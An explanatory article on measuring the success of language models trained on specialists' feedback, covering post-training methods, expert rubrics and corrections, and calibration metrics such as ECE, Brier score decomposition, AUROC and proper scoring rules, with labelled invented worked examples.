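# Measuring success in expert-trained language models: calibration error, expert approval and domain accuracy

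## What is an expert-trained language model, and what would success mean?

An expert-trained language model is one that its developers have trained further on the work or judgement of specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, chemists or architects. The specialists write example answers, choose between answers, correct drafts or write the criteria a good answer must meet, and the developers turn this work into training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), the company Mercor places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts to produce such data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

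A developer can judge whether such training worked by checking how often the model is right, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether specialists approve of its answers, and how well the answers read. Some of these results can improve while others get worse.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run it over an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida,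 an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

This further training, which developers call post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model questions paired with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable, using the same next-word method as before.

Next come comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many such pairs the developers fit a second model, a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score s. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

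P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs.

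The score can also come from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts the "learned" judge of preference training with checks such as a unit test for code or an exact match with a known answer. Much specialist work has no such check. No program can decide whether a discharge summary is good, for example, which is one reason developers pay experts to judge such work.

### Where the specialists come in

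The software company Autodesk used architects at each of these stages to train FLOORA, a model that draws floor plans for apartment buildings. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka et al., 2026) describes how the model produced four layouts for each building outline, and practising architects rated and ranked all four, then edited their top choice. The edited layouts gave the model about 10,000 demonstrations to imitate. The rankings provided 90,000 pairs for training a reward model. In the last stage, the team combined the reward model's score with automatic checks, such as checks that rooms stay inside the building and don't overlap.

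In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions that users of public chatbots had already compared, and had three physicians judge each pair. The physicians agreed with the users' choices only 60 to 64% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, which implies roughly 70% agreement between any two of them. So physicians do want different things from lay users, though they also often disagree with each other.

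Corrections are appealing training material because a doctor who edits an AI-drafted note supplies both the faulty version and the repaired one, but some edits add information the model had no way of knowing. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-taking product and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the model's input. For example, the doctor might have seen a recent lab result that the model never received. A model that imitates such edits learns to invent details. Training on raw edits increased unsupported content in the models' summaries. When the unsupported and purely personal edits were filtered out, most of the improvement from training remained and the summaries stayed largely faithful to the record. The training edits were simulated from patterns in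 real edits, which are not public, so the size of the effect in live use is uncertain, though the mechanism is hardly in doubt.

Specialists can also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular task. The largest well-known effort is OpenAI's health test HealthBench. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. Rubrics can be used for training as well as testing. Lyu and colleagues had a language model draft criteria for each of their 7,034 pairs. One physician then revised the criteria, and a second audited the revision. All the physicians' work, including the fresh judgements, took 632 hours and cost about $15,000.

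Ordinary paid raters do a different job from experts, mostly applying a standard the developer has set. Developers have typically relied on crowdworkers of varying expertise and attention, and most merge their labels by majority vote, as *REALM* (2026) describes. Voting averages out carelessness but cannot add knowledge that none of the raters has. For *ProfBench*, a test of professional work, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 38 people with doctorates, MBAs or comparable experience, and admitted them only after a test in their own field. Each specialist set the standard by inventing a task and writing its criteria, then marked models' answers against them, spending 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers still flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

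Lambert observes that text written by stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers, but people are still essential for work at the limits of what models can do and for establishing which answers are true.

### Four measures and what each one needs

The Bradley–Terry formula fits a score to what people chose, and nothing in it refers to truth, so Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. The measures people use to judge the finished model are also proxies, and each uses different inputs.

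| Measure | Meaning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Match between the model's confidence and how often it is correct | A confidence from 0 to 1 for every answer, and a right-or-wrong mark for every answer |
| Domain accuracy | Share of specialist questions or tasks the model gets right | Questions, and an answer key or a marker who can tell right from wrong |
| Expert approval | A specialist's judgement that an answer is acceptable, or better than another | Answers, qualified judges and, for comparisons, a rival answer |
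| Fluency rating | How well an answer reads, apart from whether it is true | The text and a competent reader, who need not know the field |

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is useful because a person can take over when confidence is low. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Accuracy must be measured as well, because, as the paper points out, a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has perfect calibration.

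Measuring accuracy requires an agreed right answer, which many professional questions lack. Expert approval is appealing because it doesn't require one. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had clinicians try it in 6,924 conversations and reported that physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. That figure depends on how closely each physician checked the responses, which readers can't tell from the percentage.

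Fluency should be listed separately because it is easily confused with the other qualities. When the specialists recruited by Wang and colleagues spelled out what a good answer required, only 3% of their criteria concerned style. Nearly 63% concerned reasoning, and the rest concerned retrieving the right information. Good prose can sway experts more when they give an overall verdict after one reading than when they have to itemise their criteria.

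A model could do well on all four and still fail at the job. It is fit for purpose only if, when people use it, it achieves what the field exists to do, such as getting patients to the right care or giving clients sound advice. Judging this requires evidence about how people use the model and what happens as a result. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for patients, illustrates the difficulty. Outside researchers ran a structured test of its advice on how urgently people should seek care. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that the product is built for conversations with follow-up questions and that a single recommendation from a single prompt does not reflect typical use. The objection has some merit, but by the same reasoning a good score on single prompts would be equally weak evidence about conversations.

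### One model, before and after

Suppose a developer tests a general model on 1,000 specialist medical questions, trains it on physicians' preferences and corrections, and retests it on the same questions, which were not in the training data. The numbers below are invented and, for simplicity, the model reports only two levels of confidence in each test.

| | Before expert training | After expert training |
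|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 700 |
| Answers physicians approve | 550 | 720 |
| Fluency rating, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Higher-confidence answers | 500 at 0.80, of which 390 correct | 800 at 0.95, of which 600 correct |
| Lower-confidence answers | 500 at 0.40, of which 210 correct | 200 at 0.60, of which 100 correct |
| Expected calibration error | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The model gets 100 more questions right and physicians approve 170 more of its answers, so most people would call this a success. But at least 20 of the approved answers must be wrong, since only 700 answers are right. The model's confidence has also risen much faster than its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence, 95% should be correct, but only 75% are.

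Suppose a doctor checks every answer the model gives with confidence below 0.7 and lets the others through. Before training, the doctor checks 500 answers and misses 110 errors. After training, the doctor checks only 200 answers and misses 200 errors. The clinic therefore does worse with the better model, at least until someone notices and changes the threshold.

Training could plausibly have this effect because, as Tian and colleagues note, reinforcement learning on preferences rewards a model for concentrating its probability on the answer people like best. Calibration instead requires probabilities that match how often each answer is right. In the paper's comparison, feedback training generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's internal probabilities. This old result on one model shows that the pattern in the table can happen, but not how common it is now.

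### What a fair comparison needs

The table would mean little without its "before" column. Lyu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on their physician-checked rubrics, and its score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. Without the first score, the second would look poor. "Untrained" here means without the expert training, since the starting model had already been through ordinary post-training. Both versions should be tested with the same questions, instructions and methods of extracting confidence. This comparison can show only that the training helped. To credit the experts, a developer would also need to test a version trained on a similar amount of non-expert data.

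The questions must also be new to the model. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues split HealthBench into 3,000 questions for training and 2,000 held back for testing. They fine-tuned the same small model on answers written by another language model that had been shown the physicians' criteria. The score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions, but on the held-back questions it fluctuated and showed no lasting gain.

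Researchers have to take steps to keep test questions unseen. In the main experiment of *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), the system received feedback on 299 questions, and the researchers froze everything it had stored before testing it on the other 1,201. Reference answers replaced clinicians' corrections, so the experiment tested the learning method more than the clinicians. Wang and colleagues planned to keep half of ProfBench private so that it could not leak into later models' training data. Unseen questions should also resemble the intended use. After FLOORA imitated the architects' edits, its results improved on the outlines of real buildings but worsened on synthetic ones, so a team with only the synthetic test would have concluded that the edits had made the system worse.

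The people who judge a model's answers should not be the ones whose feedback shaped them. Training pulls a model towards the preferences of the people who supplied the data, so if they also judge the results, they are partly grading their own influence. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison that partly meets this standard. One group of physicians wrote answers to health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel compared those answers with the models'. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. However, OpenAI does not state whether any panel members also belonged to the network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions.

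## How are calibration error and reliability diagrams worked out?

Checking a language model's confidence works like checking a weather forecast, and much of the arithmetic comes from meteorology. One wet or dry day can't show whether "70% chance of rain" was a good forecast, so forecasters collect all the days with that forecast and count how many were wet.

### Perfect calibration and the ECE formula

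Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given that". Confidence has to match accuracy at every level, whether 0.35 or 0.8. A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration only makes sense for groups of answers. It also depends on the questions, so a model that is well calibrated on pharmacology may be badly calibrated on tax law.

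Nobody can check this condition exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test has a limited number of answers. A model may give confidence 0.8137 once and never again. The usual solution is to put answers with similar confidence into the same group, or bin, and compare averages. This gives the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

- N is the number of answers in the test.
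- M is the number of bins, and m stands for any one of them. With M = 10, the bins run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.
- nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, so nₘ / N is that bin's share of the test.
- accₘ is the accuracy in the bin, meaning the share of its answers that are correct.
- confₘ is the average confidence in the bin.
- The upright bars mean the size of the difference without its sign, so 0.05 too high counts the same as 0.05 too low.
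- Σ means the sum over all M bins.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE with ten bins in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). For programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, they compared the predicted probability with how often the outcome occurred. Guo and colleagues applied ECE to networks that choose among many classes, comparing the network's confidence in its choice with how often the choice was right. Studies of language models usually do the same. On a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an early network, LeNet, closely matched its accuracy. A much deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

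Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | | ECE = 0.100 |

On average, then, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points. Its average confidence is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.81, which is only 0.08 above its overall accuracy of 0.73. This difference is smaller than the ECE because the model is overconfident in the upper two groups and underconfident in the lowest, so the errors partly cancel. ECE ignores the direction of each error, so an ECE of 0.10 does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

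An average can also hide one very bad bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.15, in the bin of answers that people are most likely to accept without checking.

Getting a usable confidence score from a model that writes free text is difficult, and the choice of bins can change the result. Still, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply what the calculation needs. They looked through the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

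### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same bins. Confidence runs along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks perfect calibration.

Of the example's three points, the one for the most confident answers is at 0.95 across and 0.80 up, which is 0.15 below the diagonal. The middle point, at 0.75 across and 0.70 up, is 0.05 below it, and the last, at 0.55 across and 0.60 up, is 0.05 above. A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident, since the share of answers it got right was lower than its confidence, and a point above means it was underconfident.

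The three points lie on a straight line that rises half as steeply as the diagonal and crosses it at 0.65. When the model's confidence goes up by 0.20, its accuracy goes up by only 0.10. Higher confidence does indicate better answers, but it overstates how much better they are. If the model were equally overconfident everywhere, the points would form a line parallel to the diagonal and below it.

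A reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so readers also need those numbers. Suppose the model had given 10 answers at 0.95, 30 at 0.75 and 60 at 0.55, with the same accuracy in each group. The diagram would look identical, but ECE would be 0.06 instead of 0.10, because the worst point would represent a tenth of the answers instead of half. Accuracy is also less reliable in small groups. Four right answers out of five and 40 out of 50 both give an accuracy of 0.80, but one more error would lower the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.78.

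Guo and colleagues deal with this by drawing a histogram of the confidences above the diagram. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out points with fewer than ten answers. Some such precaution is necessary with language models because their confidences tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, so the left half of a diagram for such a model is based on few answers.

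### The Brier score and its three parts

ECE works with averages over groups. The Brier score looks at every answer separately:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gives confidence 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one scores 0, and a model that does the reverse scores 1.

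In the example, a correct answer at confidence 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The calculation for each group is:

- at 0.95: 40 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025 = 9.125
- at 0.75: 21 × 0.0625 + 9 × 0.5625 = 6.375
- at 0.55: 12 × 0.2025 + 8 × 0.3025 = 4.850

The sum is 20.35, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.2035. The ten confident errors account for 44% of it.

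The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to issue whatever forecast would score best instead of the one they believed. He also published a small reliability table for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

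A Brier score of 0.2035 is hard to interpret, because the result depends on how accurate the model is, how honest its numbers are and how well they separate good answers from bad. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the score apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With A for the overall accuracy, and the sums again running over the groups, the parts are as follows.

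**Reliability** = Σ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)². This is the calibration part, and it resembles ECE except that it squares the gaps. Despite the name, a higher value means worse calibration. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0125.

**Resolution** = Σ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − A)². It measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy. A high value is good because it means the confidence levels separate better answers from worse ones, so the formula subtracts it. Here it is 0.5 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.13² = 0.0061.

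**Uncertainty** = A × (1 − A), which here is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971. It depends only on how often the model is right.

Together they give 0.0125 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.2035, as they should.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to reach the same numbers. The first step replaces each answer's confidence with its group's actual accuracy, so 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.60. This lowers the Brier score by 0.0125, to 0.1910. That decrease is the reliability term, which measures how much the model's misstated confidence worsens its score. The second step replaces the group accuracies with the overall accuracy, 0.73, which raises the score by 0.0061, to 0.1971. That increase is the resolution, which measures how much the grouping improves the score.

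The parts add up exactly here because all the answers in a group share one confidence. Bins usually mix several confidence values, and averaging them leaves a small remainder. Siegert's differences avoid this remainder because they start from the Brier score of the original confidences.

### Why "0.73" every time looks so good

The last step in that calculation shows a serious weakness in ECE. If a model gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.73 and 73 of them are right, they all fall in one bin where average confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score of 0.1971 is also better than the original model's 0.2035. Yet its confidence scores would not help a doctor tell the 27 wrong answers from the 73 right ones.

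The constant gets a better Brier score than the original model because the model's confidences are so exaggerated. The information they carry lowers the score by 0.0061, but the exaggeration raises it by twice as much. After recalibration, the model scores 0.1910, which is better than the constant's 0.1971. ECE doesn't distinguish between the recalibrated model and the constant, since it is zero for both.

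The random guesser from the previous section, whose confidence is always 50%, gets a perfect ECE in the same way. High accuracy makes the problem harder to notice. If a model is right 95% of the time and its confidence is always 0.97, its ECE is only 0.02, which is why *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE.

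Confidence signals can have similar calibration errors but differ greatly in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared the confidence that models stated, the agreement among their repeated answers, and a signal taken from inside the network. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to rank. But the agreement signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that ECE alone would not show. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since the pooled figures cover a somewhat different set for each signal.

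### Measuring discrimination with AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists with brain scans. One reader rated the scans of 109 patients, 51 with a disease and 58 without, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area was 0.893, so the reader rated the diseased patient's scan as more suspicious in about 89% of the possible pairs, with ties again counting half.

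The worked example has 73 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, which makes 73 × 27 = 1,971 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 40 × (9 + 8) + 21 × 8 = 848 pairs, and the confidences are equal in 40 × 10 + 21 × 9 + 12 × 8 = 685. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (848 + 342.5) / 1,971 = 0.604. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average and perfect separation scores 1, so this model's confidences separate correct answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.73 makes all 1,971 pairs ties, and the AUROC is then exactly 0.5.

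Each point on the curve comes from a different confidence cut-off. If a clinic accepts only answers with confidence 0.95, it accepts 55% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.75, it accepts 84% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and at 0.55 it accepts everything. Plotting the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, and joining the points starting from zero, gives a curve with an area of 0.604 beneath it.

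This calculation uses only the order of the confidences, not their size. The table below keeps the same 100 answers and changes only each group's confidence.

| Confidence for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 (original) | 0.10 | 0.2035 | 0.604 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.1910 | 0.604 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 (inflated) | 0.25 | 0.2600 | 0.604 |
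| 0.73 for every answer | 0 | 0.1971 | 0.500 |

An overconfident model has the same AUROC as its recalibrated version, even though it could do real damage if people trusted its confidence scores. Naeini and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a classifier separated two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99%, but had an ECE of 0.14. Recalibrating its scores reduced the ECE to about zero without affecting the separation.

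Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, partly because it is harder to interpret. That is reasonable when a person sees a single answer with its confidence. But a clinic that sends its least certain answers to a doctor depends more on the ranking, and poor ranking is harder to repair. A developer can correct exaggerated confidences with a simple adjustment learned from some marked answers, but an adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences and any ties cannot raise the AUROC.

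In the previous section's invented medical example, expert training raised the model's ECE from 0.02 to 0.18, which recalibration could fix. But training also lowered its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.60, so even after recalibration, the model's confidence would be a worse guide than before to which answers need checking.

AUROC can also be high when a confidence estimate ignores the answer it is rating. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimate based only on the question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost perfect ECE, because it gave easy questions high confidence and hard ones low confidence. Such an estimate can help decide which questions to pass to an expert, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

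### Proper scoring rules

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

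The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct and the model reports confidence r. The expected penalty is

q × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × r² = q × (1 − q) + (r − q)²

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r equals q. With q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

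Squaring is essential here. If the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training on that rule would teach it to exaggerate.

ECE isn't strictly proper, because a model that can tell its 90% answers from its 50% answers scores just as well if it reports their average confidence for all of them. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si and Min (2022) objected that the usual evaluation therefore encourages a mediocre confidence for every answer. Their alternative, MacroCE, averages the error separately over correct and wrong answers and gives the two averages equal weight. Any constant confidence then scores 0.5, and the original model in the example does slightly better at 0.47. But MacroCE uses plain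 distances, so it also rewards exaggeration, which makes it better suited to detecting constant confidence than to serving as a training target.

Even with a proper scoring rule, training may not find the report that would score best. In their study of stated confidence, Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model initially reported a handful of high values and rarely tried low ones, so it had few chances to learn that a low value would earn a higher reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

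*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together because each can miss problems that another detects. Accuracy should be reported with them, particularly when comparing the Brier scores of different models. Even on identical questions, each model predicts whether its own answers are correct, so the Brier score's uncertainty term varies with the model's accuracy. That term is largest, at 0.25, for a model that is right half the time.

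This can lead to odd comparisons. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models with an imaginary guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.25. The guesser's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. A model can lose to the guesser even if most of its answers are right. The model in the worked example got 73% right and would still lose, with a score of 0.2035. A fairer benchmark for any model is the score it would get by always reporting its own accuracy. The human tester in *ConfidenceBench* answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, so always reporting 0.705 would have scored 0.208. The tester actually scored 0.105, about half that, which requires a good sense of which answers are guesses.

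## Where does the confidence score come from when a model writes free text?

An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and its confidence in the label it picks is that label's probability. A language model assigns probabilities only to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When it writes that an infection is viral and antibiotics won't help, the output doesn't include the probability that this is true. Researchers have to construct a confidence score, and their choice of method can change a model's calibration error severalfold.

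### Five sources of confidence

| Source | How researchers get the number | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct | Text only |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true" | Token probabilities, or many repeated true-or-false replies |
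| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how many answers mean the same | Text only, but several runs |
| Hedging words | Translate words such as "probably" into numbers | Text only |

Many companies do not release token probabilities, which limits the ways confidence can be estimated. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of estimating confidence in a diagnosis, and only 11 work with a model that returns nothing but text.

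The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is true. The usual correction, which Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, set out in logarithms, averages over the T tokens. Converted back to a probability, it is the geometric mean:

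confidence = exp( (1 / T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens) )

Averaging creates a different problem, because the predictable later tokens of a long technical term raise the average even when the model is unsure which diagnosis to give. Ren and colleagues describe a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", that a model wrote as five tokens. The model was very unsure about the first, "Ant", but the rest were almost inevitable after that, so the plain average of the five probabilities was 0.754. For example, probabilities of 0.05 for the first token and 0.93 for each of the others would give that average, but their geometric mean would be 0.52 and their product 0.04.

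Confidence in free text is also hard to measure because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest models it tested were well calibrated on lettered options, which avoid this problem because each answer is a single token.

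Asking for a percentage avoids both problems. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its own full answer, then gives a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The drawback is that these numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale, as described earlier. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models can do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often at higher percentages, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave percentages either around 25% or above 80%.

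Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which the model judges whether its proposed answer is true instead of stating its confidence as a number. The prompt contains the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the researcher calculates p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Because the response is a single letter, its probability isn't split across paraphrases, but models tend to find their own answers plausible. Including several of the model's other attempts in the prompt improved its judgement.

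Researchers might measure agreement by asking the same question 16 times and grouping the answers by meaning, usually with the help of a language model. If 12 of the 16 runs give the same diagnosis, that diagnosis gets a confidence score of 0.75. This method assumes that variation between runs reflects uncertainty about the world, but it doesn't always. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen far more flu cases may answer "flu" nearly every time, so agreement is high even though a fever alone is weak evidence for flu.

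### One model with several calibration errors

Tian and colleagues compared these sources in 2023, on chat models that developers have long since replaced. Their results for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 science exam questions show how much the source matters:

| Source | ECE |
|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 0.312 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.256 |
| Stated percentage | 0.234 |
| Four guesses with a probability for each, keeping the most probable | 0.065 |

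GPT-3.5 was fairly well calibrated by the last measure and badly calibrated by the first. Listing several guesses may help for the same reason that considering the opposite reduces overconfidence in people.

The paper is best known for finding that chat models' stated confidence is usually better calibrated than their underlying probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.068 with stated percentages and 0.140 with its probabilities. But the paper estimated those probabilities from ten repeated answers, because many of the models did not provide token probabilities, so its baseline was a form of agreement among answers. Stated confidence was sometimes worse, as on the science questions, where Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.265 with stated percentages and 0.216 with agreement.

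Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found the opposite order in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where they tested an open reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 short factual questions.

| Source | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it is never smaller than the ECE from the same bins. An error of 0.251 is still poor, but agreement would help a clinic find the doubtful answers. The stated percentage would hardly help, because it was nearly always close to 100%.

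Even agreement did not behave like a proper probability. Matta and colleagues also used two-step questions, which can be answered correctly only if the second step is right. Confidence in the second step, with the first already answered, should therefore be at least as high as confidence in the whole question, but it was lower 31% of the time.

### Why recent comparisons disagree

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Only agreement between repeated runs was well calibrated. Ordinary chat models' stated percentages had no relation to accuracy, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Multiplying the confidences of all the tokens gave scores close to zero, because a thousand tokens at 0.99 each have a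 product of 0.00004. Agreement was easy to judge because each answer ended in a number or a verdict on a given option, but it is much harder to judge between two letters of legal advice.

Medical results are less clear. Ren and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 more and more of each patient's case, from 1% to all of it. Methods based on the model's own assessment were best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on two of the three datasets, while agreement was best on the third, a set of medical licensing questions. Kapikiran and colleagues compared nine scoring methods on general, academic and medical datasets, using a large and a small model on each. Four of the nine methods ranked first in at least one of the six combinations.

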